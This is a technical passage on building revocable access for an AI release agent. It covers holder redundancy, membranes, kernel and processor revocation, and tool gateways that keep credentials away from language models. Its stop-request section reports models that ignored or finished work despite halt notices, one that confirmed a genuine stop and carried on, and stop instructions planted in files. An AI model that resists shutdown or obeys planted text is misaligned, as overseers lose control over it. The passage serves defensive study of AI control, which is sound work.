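| Two of two, together | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three, together | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The last two wrongful-use figures are somewhat too high because two bad decisions made months apart are counted as agreement between the holders.

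A second independent holder is usually worth having. If the agent causes one emergency a year, the second holder lowers the chance of missing it by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrongful revocation by 1.96 points. Adding that holder is worthwhile if a missed revocation does more than about twice as much harm as a wrongful one. A third holder lowers the chance of a miss by only 0.0099 points and raises the chance of a wrongful revocation by another 1.92 points, so a missed revocation would have to do about 194 times as much harm to justify adding one.

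It is better to let any one of the three holders withdraw the agent's access and require two to restore it. If withdrawing access also required two, the agent would keep publishing while somebody woke a second holder.

These figures depend heavily on the holders' absences being independent. The chance that neither of two holders can act is the 1% chance that the first is unreachable, multiplied by the chance that the second is unreachable when the first is. If they share a login service whose failures cause half of the first holder's absences, the result is at least 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% for independent absences. If the second is always unreachable when the first is, the result is 1%, the same as with one holder. Two engineers on opposite shifts might do better than 0.01%, because one is awake when the other is asleep.

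The emergency itself may also make the holders unavailable. A bad release could break the company's login system, which both holders need to use their handles, so how reachable they are in ordinary weeks is a poor guide to whether they could revoke in that emergency. The operator can test this by switching off the login service in a drill and asking each holder to revoke a test grant. Shared causes also affect wrongful use. If both holders respond to the same faulty alarm, the second holder adds less risk of wrongful use than the table suggests.

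One holder should have the job of revoking, with the others as backups, because a holder who is reachable may still not act. Perez tells of a man who fell at the bottom of a Boston-area subway escalator in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone there had authority to use it.

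A revocation can also reach only part of a system. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example with eight gateways that store an agent's access. Four keep the old access after the revocation, and the agent can still change files and databases through them. The 0.01% measures only whether someone can use a handle, so a design with several forwarders must also ensure the handle reaches all of them.

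In a sensible arrangement for the release agent, the operator keeps the permanent revoke handle and the gate's `enable` method, the engineer on call gets a lent handle, and the supervising service gets only `disable`. A false alarm at night then causes a pause that the operator can reverse in the morning.

### Asking the agent to stop

An operator could instead tell the agent to stop. This fails the first requirement for any withdrawal, because a crashed agent can't comply, but it might be good enough for running agents. Munirathinam tested this approach in June 2026 with the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text from a server requesting that AI agents leave or stop what they are doing. Munirathinam compares it to robots.txt, the file websites use to request that automated crawlers stay away, and stresses that it is not a security control.

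In the first kind of test, Munirathinam asked each agent to log in to a server and check its free disk space. The login worked, but the server displayed a notice that prohibited automated access. In the second kind, an agent was checking a server's health when it received a notice to halt after its first or second command. Munirathinam counted the agent as stopping only if it ran no more commands.

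| Model | Refused at the door | Stopped mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, and 0 of 20 in a repeat |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

The four models that reliably engaged with the notice refused at the start in 55% to 100% of trials. Llama noticed the notice in only three of its twenty trials. The two OpenAI models never stopped mid-task in the original 40 trials, while Gemini stopped in 80% of its trials. Gemini was the least likely of the four to refuse at the start, so an operator can't use an agent's initial refusals to predict whether it will stop later.

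When Munirathinam added the halt notice to the output of a command, the OpenAI models mentioned it in none of 20 trials. When it came as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20, but only after finishing the remaining commands. Some of this continued work may have been wrapping up rather than defiance, since the task had only about four steps and the commands only read data.

Munirathinam then put the stop into the software around the agent. A small program scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the agent's loop when it found one. It stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models. On the same simulated task, the agents stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. The perfect score shows only that the program works, because the models could not affect the outcome. The program can also stop only a loop that the operator controls, so an agent running elsewhere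 would continue.

Most of these models were old when Munirathinam tested them; GPT-4o, for instance, came out in 2024. In October, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) published newer results in *ShutdownMod*. In 63,000 tests, they inserted stop requests into recordings of coding work and asked seven models to respond. The models could use a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time on each of the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set.

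Newer models are much better at stopping when they can check who is asking. Without the signature check, failure to comply on the same tasks rose to 23% for Fable 5 and 47.5% for Qwen. Even with the check, some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on, including Kimi K3, which explained that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. The tests also blocked the models' commands and looked only at their immediate responses, so they don't show whether an agent would stay stopped or would try to prevent the request from being sent.

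Strangers can also stop an agent that readily obeys stop requests. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working, with no signature check available. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Munirathinam's interceptor has a similar weakness because it reacts to text in tool results, so anyone who can write that text can trigger it. A revoke handle avoids this problem because only someone who holds it can use it.

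### What a request is still good for

A request to stop can include information that a revocation doesn't. The Recuse Signal has fields for a contact, an identifier that ties the notice to a log entry, and a reason, such as a change freeze or a suspected compromise. An agent that understands why it must stop can save its notes, report which servers have the new version and avoid useless retries. But the operator shouldn't rely on the agent to pass a notice along. When Munirathinam's server displayed a warning that allowed agents to continue, none of them mentioned it in 100 trials.

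For a planned withdrawal such as the holiday freeze, the operator can ask the agent to finish by six o'clock, then revoke its capability at six regardless of its answer. After a planted instruction or a bad release, the operator should revoke first and explain afterwards.

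## Closing the ways around the revocable reference

Revocation works only if the release agent can't bypass the forwarder to reach the release service. An ordinary reply from the service may give the agent a way around the forwarder.

### How a reply lets the agent keep publishing

So far, `publish` has returned a receipt, which is only text. Suppose the service's programmers change it to return a "release" object, so that callers can check a release, undo it or replace it:

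```js
const release = agentPublisher.publish("4.2");
// the operator revokes the agent's access here
release.replaceWith("4.3");   // still goes live
```

The forwarder passed the release object back unchanged. That object has its own reference to the service, so calls to `replaceWith` bypass the forwarder. The agent has only used a documented feature, and the operator has no indication that the revocation was incomplete.

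A reply can cause this problem even if it doesn't contain the service. For example, a release object whose only method is `undo` still lets the agent put an old version back into production. A reviewer should therefore check what each returned object lets the agent do.

Swasey and colleagues call a value safe to share if no code could extract a direct reference to private state from it. Their proof for the caretaker requires the wrapped function to return only safe values whenever it is given a safe value, and the new `publish` does not meet this requirement.

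A leaked reference can also undo limits on what the agent may do. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* describes an architect, Alice, who shares a file of blueprints with a builder, Bob. Alice gives Bob a revocable forwarder, which sends his messages to a second forwarder that passes only `read` messages to the file. This is meant to let Bob read the blueprints until Alice revokes his access, but never change them. Stefan and Mitchell point out that a read-only forwarder fails if the file answers `read` with a reference to itself. Bob could then use that reference to write to the file, even after Alice revoked his access.

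The simplest repair is to have `publish` return only data, such as a version number and a line of status text, so that the plain forwarder is enough. The operator could also write a forwarder for the release object by hand and have it share the first forwarder's `target` variable. This is manageable for a service with two or three kinds of object, but it fails without warning when a programmer adds another. A membrane creates the forwarders automatically.

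### How a membrane works

A membrane is a set of forwarders that also wraps every reference passing through it, so that one act revokes them all. It has the service's objects on one side and the agent's on the other. Each forwarder, or wrapper, stands in for an object on the opposite side, and a table records which wrapper belongs to which original. These are the rules:

```
pass(value):
    the table is gone               -> an error
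    value is plain data             -> the same value
    value is a wrapper in the table -> the original it stands for
    value already has a wrapper     -> that wrapper
    anything else                   -> a new wrapper, added to the table

when a wrapper receives a message:
    find its original in the table, or return an error
    pass each argument, deliver the message, pass the reply

revoke:
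    discard the table
```

A "reply" here includes any error the service throws, since an error can carry references too.

The operator creates the membrane around the release service and gives the agent the service's wrapper. The next table shows one call to `publish` and a later request about the same release. In the call, the agent passes an object called `progress`, which the service can notify as the release advances.

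| Event | What the sender passes | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `publish` | The text "4.2" and `progress` | The text "4.2" and a new wrapper for `progress` |
| The service reports that it is halfway | The number 50 | The number 50 |
| The service replies | The release object | A new wrapper for the release object |
| The agent asks the service to compare this release with the last one | The wrapper for the release object | The original release object |

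The membrane's table now has three entries: the service, `progress` and the release object. When the operator revokes, all three wrappers stop working. The agent can't call `publish`, and `replaceWith` returns an error.

After revocation, the service can't use its wrapper for `progress` either. Hackage specifies the same behaviour for the Haskell library, where calls in both directions fail. This stops the service from passing the agent a fresh reference through a callback, but the service will also get an error the next time it reports progress. Its programmers should make it ignore that error, or revoking one agent's access could interrupt a release that other people depend on.

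In the last row of the table, the membrane passes the original object unwrapped. Yang (2013) notes that unwrapping skips the security checks, which is acceptable only because the object is returning to its own side. The rule is therefore safe only when a membrane has exactly two sides. If one membrane separated the service, the release agent and the mobile app's agent from one another, a wrapper passed between the two agents would become a direct reference to the service's object. Each agent should have its own membrane, or the table should record which side each original belongs to.

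Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, trace the idea of a membrane to users of the E language, who wanted one group of objects to give another group only revocable access. They use "membrane" for a different mechanism, in which the language keeps a list of the references a piece of code may use. Code can then hold a reference it isn't allowed to use, which brings back the risk of confused deputies. They therefore recommend their mechanism only as a backup to careful choices about what to hand out. Wrapping doesn't have this drawback, because the wrapper and the original are different references.

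### What a membrane costs

Miller gives a working membrane in fewer than thirty lines of E. It has no table and never unwraps anything, so it makes a new wrapper each time a reference crosses the membrane. Miller says it has the right security properties but isn't yet efficient enough for practical use.

Without a table in the membrane, wrappers accumulate quickly. An agent that fetches the same 500 old releases every minute would receive 720,000 wrappers a day, compared with 500 with a table. An object that goes back and forth gains two layers of wrapping on each round trip. After 50 round trips, it has 101 layers, and every message to it has to go through all of them.

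A membrane that uses a table needs memory for one wrapper and its table entries for each object that has crossed. The table should hold its entries weakly, so that an entry doesn't by itself keep an object in memory. Otherwise, the table would keep every release object the agent had ever seen. Each message takes one table lookup to find its target and another for each reference it carries. The lookup time is negligible for a release that takes minutes, but not for a program that makes millions of small calls. Membranes are still practical in demanding software. Swasey and colleagues note that the Firefox browser uses an elaborate one to enforce its rules on separating websites.

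The table also preserves object identity, so a program can tell whether two references lead to the same object. For example, if the agent asks the service to stop notifying `progress`, the service can recognise the object it received earlier only if it gets the same wrapper both times. Identity is not preserved between membranes. The release agent and the mobile app's agent hold different wrappers for the same release, so they need to compare release numbers instead.

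A membrane can also cut off more than the operator intends. If the agent should still be able to check on old releases after losing the power to publish, the operator needs to grant that access through a separate membrane.

### What the formal checks found

Ordinary testing can miss flaws that depend on the timing of events. A model checker takes a simplified description of a system, tries every order in which its events could happen, and reports any order that breaks a stated rule. In 2008, Murray used the model checker FDR on membranes, letting the untrusted objects send anything they held to anything they could reach. In 2011, Stefan and Mitchell repeated and extended this work with another checker, Murϕ.

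Both studies found that a membrane never let a bare reference through, whether its objects took turns or ran concurrently. Revocation was also reliable when objects took turns, but when they ran concurrently, the forwarder could deliver a message after the operator had revoked access. In both models, the forwarder queried a separate object to check whether access was still on and waited for the reply, which could be out of date by the time the forwarder used it. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the fault in E code running across three processes.

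No revocation may come between checking the agent's status and delivering its message, so a forwarder must not look up the status in a database and then publish. Stefan and Mitchell fix this by putting the on/off setting in the object that delivers the messages, so that both steps happen in one place. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design and found no violation.

Swasey and colleagues use a lock instead. Their caretaker holds it from the check until the call finishes, and disabling the caretaker requires the same lock. If a release takes four minutes and the operator revokes access after one, the revocation waits three more. Once it returns, the operator knows that no call is still running. But if the service is waiting for a crashed agent to answer a notification, the revocation might never take effect, which violates the requirement that revocation work even if the agent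 does nothing. For long operations, holding the lock only while handing the request to the service is better. Revocation is then quick, although the service may still be working on a request it has already accepted.

Checking with Murϕ also revealed a problem that Murray's analysis had not. The instruction to revoke may arrive late, and an agent might be able to delay it by keeping the network or the processor busy. The repaired design has this problem too. Stefan and Mitchell propose removing it by merging the operator's program with the delivering object. This has the same drawback as running the forwarder on the operator's machine, and a dead man's switch is again the alternative.

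The revoke handle also has to keep working. Jaradin and colleagues warn that someone could defeat revocation by confining the revoker so that nobody can use it. With wrappers, this could happen by accident, because a handle that crosses a membrane gets wrapped like any other reference and stops working when someone revokes that membrane. The operator should get the handle directly from the program that created it, rather than through a membrane that somebody else controls.

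These models contained only a few objects and didn't directly represent the creation of new ones. *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (Murray, 2010) later showed how to extend such results to systems of any size. It used a weaker definition of revocation for membranes whose objects run concurrently. According to the 2008 paper, its results apply only to the implementations it examined, so a designer who changes one should check it again.

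### Data the agent has already read

A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped because data provides only what Miller calls "irrevocable knowledge". Revocation can't take back a customer list the agent has already read, and wrapping the text wouldn't help, because an agent that can read it can copy it.

The operator can only limit what the agent reads in the first place. If the agent needs to know whether errors increased after a release, the forwarder can return yes or no instead of the whole error log.

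Data is more dangerous when it grants access. Miller and Shapiro observe that knowledge, rather than permission, limits who can have a piece of data. For example, anyone who works out somebody's private key has that key. Suppose `publish` returned a web address containing a secret code for managing the release. A membrane would let the address through as text, and the code would still work after revocation.

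Stefan and Mitchell found this problem in TahoeLAFS, a file system whose capabilities are strings of characters. The system can't distinguish a capability from other text, so nobody can build a membrane for it. Its designers intended read-only access to a directory to give only read-only access to its contents, but Stefan and Mitchell confirmed on a public test system that this didn't always hold.

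The designer must ensure that anything granting access crosses the membrane as a reference. The service should keep secret codes on its own side and return an object that uses them on the agent's behalf. If the agent has already seen a code, the operator must get the service to cancel it.

### Access the agent holds by another route

The agent may also have a password in a settings file from an earlier job, or a key that an engineer once lent it. It can use these without going through a forwarder, so revoking a forwarder doesn't affect them. Miller and Shapiro limit revocation to what each party granted. Alice can withdraw access she gave Bob, but she can't remove rights he already had, because that would violate his security.

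They suggest starting a new program in a controlled environment that contains only chosen references. They compare the entry rule to asking visitors to leave their phones at the door. The release agent would therefore start with no inherited settings, stored passwords or open network connections, and would receive every reference through a membrane. A gateway can hold any passwords the agent's tools need, so the agent never receives them.

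The release agent's reference to the mobile app's agent should also go through the membrane. Otherwise, the release agent could still ask the mobile app's agent to publish for it after losing its own access. The publishing request would reach the service through the other agent's valid forwarder, and the service could not determine who had originally asked for it.

When an agent is already running on another company's machines, the operator can't control its starting conditions. The operator should instead list every account, key and password the agent is known to have, and get the service that accepts each one to cancel it. A drill can test the list by revoking a test grant and then trying to publish by every listed route. Any attempt that succeeds reveals a gap. Even if every attempt fails, the agent may still have a route that nobody listed.

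## Using revocation built into an operating system or processor

A forwarder is ordinary code that a programmer has to write correctly for each service. Some operating systems and processors can revoke access themselves. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what every other program can reach, usually does this. An operator relying on such a mechanism needs to know who can trigger it, which varies by design.

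### Raising a version count

KeyKOS is an operating system in which programs reach every object through capabilities, called keys. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that it began running production applications in January 1983. KeyKOS and its successor EROS use allocation counts to revoke keys. Every object has an allocation count, and every key carries the count its object had when the kernel made the key. The kernel compares the two counts when a program uses the key.

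Suppose the release agent's key and the object it names both carry the count 7. When someone destroys the object, the kernel raises the object's count to 8. The agent's key still carries 7, so the key and every copy of it stop working, without the kernel having to find the copies.

To make the check fast, EROS caches part of it. Shapiro, Farber and Smith (1996) explain in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* that when a program first uses a key, the kernel puts a pointer in it to an entry in a table of objects, so later uses skip the search. Destroying the object invalidates that entry, so the shortcut stops working too. The dead keys are useless even before a background task clears them out. Going through the table takes one extra memory reference, which they expected to take negligible time compared with entering the kernel. Shapiro (2004) reported in *Thinking About Capabilities*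 that, in the common case, calls in EROS were not measurably slower than in L4, another small kernel.

A counter eventually wraps around to zero, and a very old key could then match again. A 16-bit count that rises at most once every five minutes lasts about 227 days, while a 24-bit count that rises at most once a minute lasts almost 32 years. EROS uses a 48-bit count.

Whoever supplied an object's storage has the power to revoke it. A program that asks for a new object also provides a "space bank", a capability for a supply of storage. In *Approaches to storage allocation*, Shapiro (2005) explains that the bank's holder can destroy it at any time, along with every object allocated from it. This prevents anyone from keeping storage that its supplier wants back, but a server has to handle its clients' objects suddenly disappearing.

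Destroying an object cuts off everyone who has a key to it, so the operator shouldn't revoke the agent's access by destroying the release service. The operator could instead allocate a small forwarder for the agent from a separate bank and revoke access by destroying that bank, which would make the bank the revoke handle. If the agent supplied the bank, the agent, not the operator, would hold the handle.

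### Breaking a link

Hydra, a 1970s operating system from Carnegie-Mellon University, put a link called an alias between a capability and its object. The alias is a variant of Redell's scheme. Cohen and Jefferson write in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* that a new capability for an alias includes a special right to break the link. The holder of this right can also restore the link, but only with a capability for the original object.

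Hydra lets a program remove rights from a capability before sharing it. The operator would keep a capability that can break an alias's link and give the agent a copy without that right. The agent could put a second alias in front of the first before passing access to a helper program. It could then cut off the helper but couldn't interfere with the operator's link.

Hydra's designers deliberately let trusted programs, such as a file system, bypass the alias. When such a program worked on an object, the kernel gave it a capability for the object itself, so that a revocation couldn't leave a file half written. Cohen and Jefferson admit that a badly behaved trusted program could let its callers obtain direct capabilities the same way, which revocation would not affect. Hydra also couldn't notify the person revoking when the last protected operation had finished.

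Aliases were still unfinished when Cohen and Jefferson wrote. A later survey of early systems, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, lists only IBM's System/38 as having attempted revocation. Some System/38 capabilities carried no access rights. When a program used one, the machine looked up the rights in a user profile, which the object's owner could change. This is close to an access list and has a similar drawback. A program couldn't always share such a capability with another process, because the rights depended on whose profile the machine consulted.

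### Deleting a branch of a tree

seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C whose correctness researchers have proved formally. It keeps capabilities in tables that programs can't edit directly, and it records which capability each one came from. According to the seL4 manual, the revoke operation deletes every capability derived from a chosen one, in every program's tables, but leaves the chosen one in place.

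The example below has five capabilities for one endpoint, a kernel object through which programs exchange messages. The release service receives its requests through this endpoint. The kernel attaches a number, called a badge, to each message so the service can tell which capability the sender used.

```
A  operator: the original capability
├── B  release service: a copy for receiving messages
└── C  operator: a capability with the release agent's badge
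    ├── D  release agent: a copy of C
    └── E  helper program: a copy of D, made by the agent
```

| Revoke at | What the kernel deletes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D and E | The service can't receive requests from anyone |
| B | Nothing | None |
| C | D and E | The agent and its helper lose access |
| D | Nothing | None |
| E | Nothing | None |

The operator should revoke at C, because that doesn't affect the engineer on call, who would have a separate badged capability under A. The operator must also keep C and give the agent only a copy. If the operator moved C itself into the agent's table, revoking at C would no longer stop the agent, and revoking at A would stop everyone.

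Deleting C removes it from the operator's table but leaves D and E working. An operator who deletes C instead of revoking at it therefore loses the revoke handle without ending the access.

Calling revoke on D doesn't affect E, even though the agent made E from D. Most seL4 capabilities allow only one level of copies, so a copy of D sits beside D rather than under it. In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities*, Jones (2015) asked the kernel's developers why, since an early prototype had allowed up to 128 levels. Gerwin Klein replied that the kernel had run out of bits to store the depth for some capabilities, and that nobody had yet found a design that needed deeper trees. Klein said the developers weren't particularly happy with this, but changing it would require a lot of new verification work. The restriction is still in version 15 of the manual. An agent therefore needs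 its own forwarder to revoke its helper separately.

To revoke at C, a program needs a capability for the table that contains C, so the agent must never get one. The kernel treats the endpoint as derived from the memory it occupies. Whoever holds the capability for that memory can therefore also end the agent's access, by revoking at that capability and destroying the endpoint, much as the holder of a space bank can in EROS.

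The kernel deletes descendants one at a time, so revoking a capability with more descendants takes longer. Revocation can also stop partway if it deletes the program that requested it or the table that holds the chosen capability. The operator can avoid this by keeping the revoking program and its table outside the branch. A message the agent has already tried to send may still be waiting for the service. seL4 has a separate operation for cancelling waiting messages with a given badge.

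KasperskyOS also uses an inheritance tree. But according to Kaspersky's *Revoking handles*, the system keeps revoked capabilities and returns a specific "revoked" error when a program tries to use one.

### Searching memory for old pointers

CHERI is a processor design that replaces memory pointers with capabilities. Each capability specifies a range of memory and whether its holder may read, write or run what is there. A hidden tag marks each capability as genuine, so programs can store capabilities among their other data but can't forge them.

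This freedom makes copies hard to find. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* had already noted the problem for systems that use tags: any part of memory might contain a capability, whereas a system that keeps capabilities in tables only needs to search the tables. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, therefore revokes by sweeping memory:

1. A program frees a block of memory. The allocator, the code that hands out memory, sets the block aside instead of reusing it.
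2. The allocator marks the block in a bitmap.
3. The allocator asks the kernel to sweep, using the call described in CheriBSD's *CHERI_REVOKE(2)*. The kernel looks for capabilities that point into marked blocks and disables them.
4. The allocator can now safely reuse the block.

Only the allocator can mark a block. The project's *Capability Revocation* page explains that marking requires a capability with a particular permission, which the allocator is expected to remove from everything it gives out. The agent therefore can't use the pointers it receives to start or undo a revocation.

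The sweep is meant to stop old pointers from reaching memory after someone else starts using it. It works by address, so it can't distinguish the agent's pointers from the engineer's. It also leaves a delay in which an old pointer still works, which is harmless when the block is unused but not when an operator wants to end access to something in use.

For these reasons, people who work on CHERI can describe it either as having revocation or as lacking it. *CAPSTONE*, by Yu, Watt and colleagues, describes delegation under CHERI as irrevocable, because a program that lends a capability can't be sure that the borrower kept no copy. CHERIoT RTOS, an operating system for small CHERI devices, has a hardware revoker that sweeps in the background, and its published code lets software request an interrupt when a sweep finishes. Yet in *Re: Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, David Chisnall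 (2025) writes that CHERIoT RTOS cannot revoke an arbitrary capability from a program that tries to keep it. CHERIoT RTOS can lend a capability for the duration of one call, which would suit an agent that needs access only while it answers a request.

The time a sweep takes depends mainly on how much memory it has to search, not on how many copies exist. A processor that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need 1.6 seconds to read 16 gigabytes, even if there were only one copy to find. A system can shorten the sweep by skipping memory known to contain no capabilities.

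### Capstone: lending exclusive access and taking it back

Yu and colleagues designed Capstone to give a CHERI-like processor a kind of revocation that CHERI lacks. It introduces linear capabilities, which a program can move but not copy. While one program holds a linear capability for a region of memory, no other program can access that region.

In Capstone, the operator's program can pass a linear capability to the agent and keep the means of revoking it. The program can revoke the capability even if the agent has passed it to a helper. Revocation ends the agent's access immediately, and the agent can't recover the capability without the operator's cooperation. Capstone provides in hardware the same separation as a forwarder and revoke handle, and nobody has to trust the operating system to enforce it.

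Capstone also prevents the operator's program from using revocation to steal secrets that the agent stored in the region. After revocation, the program can't read the region until it has overwritten the contents.

Yu and colleagues proved that the design has these properties and wrote an emulator that runs programs for it. They left a full hardware implementation to future work, so they simulated its speed on standard processor benchmarks and found an overhead of less than 50% compared with a conventional system. That figure is for the whole design and doesn't isolate the overhead of a revocation.

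Exclusive access is awkward for something several parties share. The release agent and the engineer couldn't both hold a linear capability for the same request buffer, so the service would need a separate buffer for each. Taking back the agent's buffer would stop the agent from submitting requests through it, but it wouldn't withdraw a request the service had already copied.

### What Capsicum lacks

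Capsicum is a FreeBSD feature that confines a program to the resources it has been given, mostly as file descriptors, and restricts what it can do with each one. Capsicum has no general way to take a descriptor back after another program has received it. FreeBSD's older `revoke` call acts on a file by name, so it can't revoke access for just one of the programs that have the file open. Only the file's owner or the superuser may use it (FreeBSD, 2025).

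In *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, posted to a FreeBSD mailing list on 7 October 2025, Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira asked how to design a descriptor that its creator could revoke. Chisnall replied that a forwarding descriptor seemed fairly easy to build, provided that revoking it also disabled any duplicates, but worried that attackers could exploit programs that check for an output descriptor and then lose it. Chisnall also questioned the benefit, because a program that can read a file may have read all of it before the revocation.

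That objection is strong for a file but weak for the release service, because revocation can still prevent each new release. Chisnall preferred to have the other program agree to close its descriptor, then use a lock to check that it had. The lock would reveal an agent that refused, but wouldn't end its access. Dos Santos Oliveira replied that programs already have to cope when the other end of a pipe closes, and that a cooperative approach solves fewer problems.

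The next day, dos Santos Oliveira proposed a call named `revokfd_create`, which would return two descriptors. One would forward operations to the original descriptor, and the creator would keep the other private and use it to revoke access. A second call, `revokfd_revoke`, would wait for operations already in progress to return, so it would never return if one of them didn't. Later operations would fail with an error.

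*Revocable (proxy) file descriptors* records a further discussion on 10 October among capability specialists. Alan Karp asked about forwarders in front of other forwarders, and dos Santos Oliveira answered that revoking one would disable everything further down the chain. Kevin Reid warned that some operations on a descriptor might return a second, lasting form of access, which is the problem membranes solve. Reid also suggested that closing the private descriptor should count as revocation. Otherwise, a crash in the program holding it could leave nobody able to revoke access.

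The proposal does not appear to have led to a patch. An operator using FreeBSD can still put a forwarder in a separate process, connect the agent to it through a socket and close the socket to revoke access. The agent never receives the underlying descriptor. The extra process has to handle every request, which matters more for reading large files than for publishing a release.

### Choosing a method

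| Method | Time to revoke | Cost per use | Who loses access | Search of the holder's memory | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version count (EROS) | Short, however many copies exist | One extra memory reference | Everyone with a key to the object | Not needed; clean-up happens later | Whoever holds the space bank |
| Breakable link (Hydra's design) | Short, apart from protected operations under way | One extra link to follow | Everyone using that alias | Not needed | Anyone with the right to break the link |
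| Derivation tree (seL4) | Grows with the number of descendants | No version count to check | One branch | Not needed; the kernel follows the tree | Whoever controls the table holding the ancestor |
| Memory sweep (CheriBSD) | Grows with the memory searched | No version count to check | Every program with an ordinary pointer to the block | Needed | The allocator |

Speed hardly matters for an agent that publishes a few releases a day, so the operator should choose mainly by who loses access and who can revoke. A branch in seL4 fits the example well because the operator can cut off the agent and its helper together without affecting the engineer. A version count or breakable link works just as well if the agent has its own object or alias. A memory sweep does not suit this task, though it helps protect the release service from errors in its own memory management.

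All four methods depend on a kernel or processor that can inspect the capability when a program uses it. If the release service runs on another company's machine and accepts a copied string as proof of access, the operator's kernel can close the agent's network connection but can't invalidate the string.

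## Giving a language-model agent revocable tools

A language model can't hold an object reference or a kernel capability, because it only reads and writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. The software around the model reads the message and runs the tool. If the release agent is a language model, its access to the release service depends on what that software does with a string such as `publish("4.3")`.

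The forwarder therefore becomes a tool gateway, a program that runs outside the agent's process and receives every tool call. The gateway holds the real credential for the release service. The model receives only a tool handle, a short string that refers to an entry in the gateway's table. The operator keeps the revoke handle, which changes that table and never appears among the model's tools.

### Why the credential stays in the gateway

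Many agents start work with easy access to credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes frameworks that run skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, directly on the user's machine. The scripts can read environment variables and stored cloud credentials without anyone granting access to each one. A model that has read a key can copy it into a log or a message to a stranger, and the copy will still work after the operator closes the gateway.

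Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company removed this risk from its hosted agents. Code written by its model Claude used to run in the same container as the credentials, so a planted instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower credentials would have helped only if Claude couldn't do much with them. Anthropic instead put the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the container. Claude calls those tools through a proxy, which fetches the credential and contacts the outside service.

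Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) tested a similar broker in *CapSeal*. When prompts tried to extract a web service's key, two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while the broker never did. No system allowed unauthorized use of a credential in these tests, so the tests show an advantage only in keeping keys secret. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical local web request.

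Keeping the key in the gateway also makes revocation selective. The operator changes one entry in the table without changing the key, so other publishers who depend on the key keep their access.

### Why the model can safely see the handle

A tool handle is text that anyone can copy, so the gateway accepts it only from the session it was issued to. Similarly, a Unix file descriptor such as 3 refers to an open file only within one process's table. CapSeal's broker gets the calling process's identity from the operating system, so an agent can't get access by claiming to be another one. The capability is therefore the handle together with the authenticated session, because the handle alone doesn't grant access.

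This matters for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. In *MCP in production*, Kearns (2026) warns that such a handle doesn't prove the caller may use it, so the server has to check the caller's identity on every call.

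File names need the same treatment. Revocation doesn't erase anything from the model's context, the text it is working from, so a file's path may still be there. In PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro built to study leftover access, a path left in the context gives access only while a live handle covers that file and operation. A tool that used the gateway's own permissions to open any path the model supplied would have the same weakness as `cp` and could become a confused deputy.

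### The life of a tool handle

PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what ends each grant and what is always forbidden. For the release agent, the process would run as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent starts with tools for reading build results and running tests. It asks for permission to publish version 4.3.
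2. **Grant.** The gateway finds a contract rule that allows publishing once the release tests pass. The agent's stated reasons can't create a rule. The gateway issues a tool handle, but nothing goes live yet.
3. **Use.** The model's next list of tools includes publishing, with the handle `h31`. The model calls it, and the gateway checks the handle and publishes the version.
4. **Closing event.** The release finishes, or the operator uses the revoke handle. The event has to come from a source the model doesn't control, such as the workflow software or an authenticated person. If the model writes that the job is complete, PORTICO records the claim but doesn't act on it.
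5. **Removal.** The gateway leaves publishing out of the next list of tools.
6. **Refusal.** If the model sends `h31` again, the gateway returns an error and publishes nothing. The model can't reopen the grant by arguing for it, because a new grant needs a new trusted event.

An epoch, a counter stored with each grant, is enough to implement the last three steps. The gateway copies the current epoch into every handle it issues:

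```js
const live = h => h.epoch === h.grant.epoch;

function listTools(session) {
  return handles.filter(h => h.session === session && live(h))
                .map(h => h.menuEntry);
}

function invoke(session, id, args) {
  const h = handles.find(h => h.id === id && h.session === session);
  if (!h) throw new Error("unknown handle");
  if (!live(h)) throw new Error("revoked");
  return h.run(args);   // adds the credential and calls the service
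}

function revoke(grant) { grant.epoch += 1; }
```

The value of `session` comes from the authenticated connection, never from the model's text. Only the operator's revoke handle can call `revoke`. In the table below, the operator raises the epoch of the release agent's publishing grant from 7 to 8.

| Tool handle | Holder | What it allows | Epoch in the handle | Grant's epoch before | Grant's epoch after | Result after |
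|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `h31` | Release agent | Publish a version | 7 | 7 | 8 | Refused |
| `h32` | Release agent | Restore the previous version | 7 | 7 | 8 | Refused |
| `h33` | Release agent | Read build results | 2 | 2 | 2 | Allowed |
| `h40` | Engineer on call | Publish a version | 4 | 4 | 4 | Allowed |

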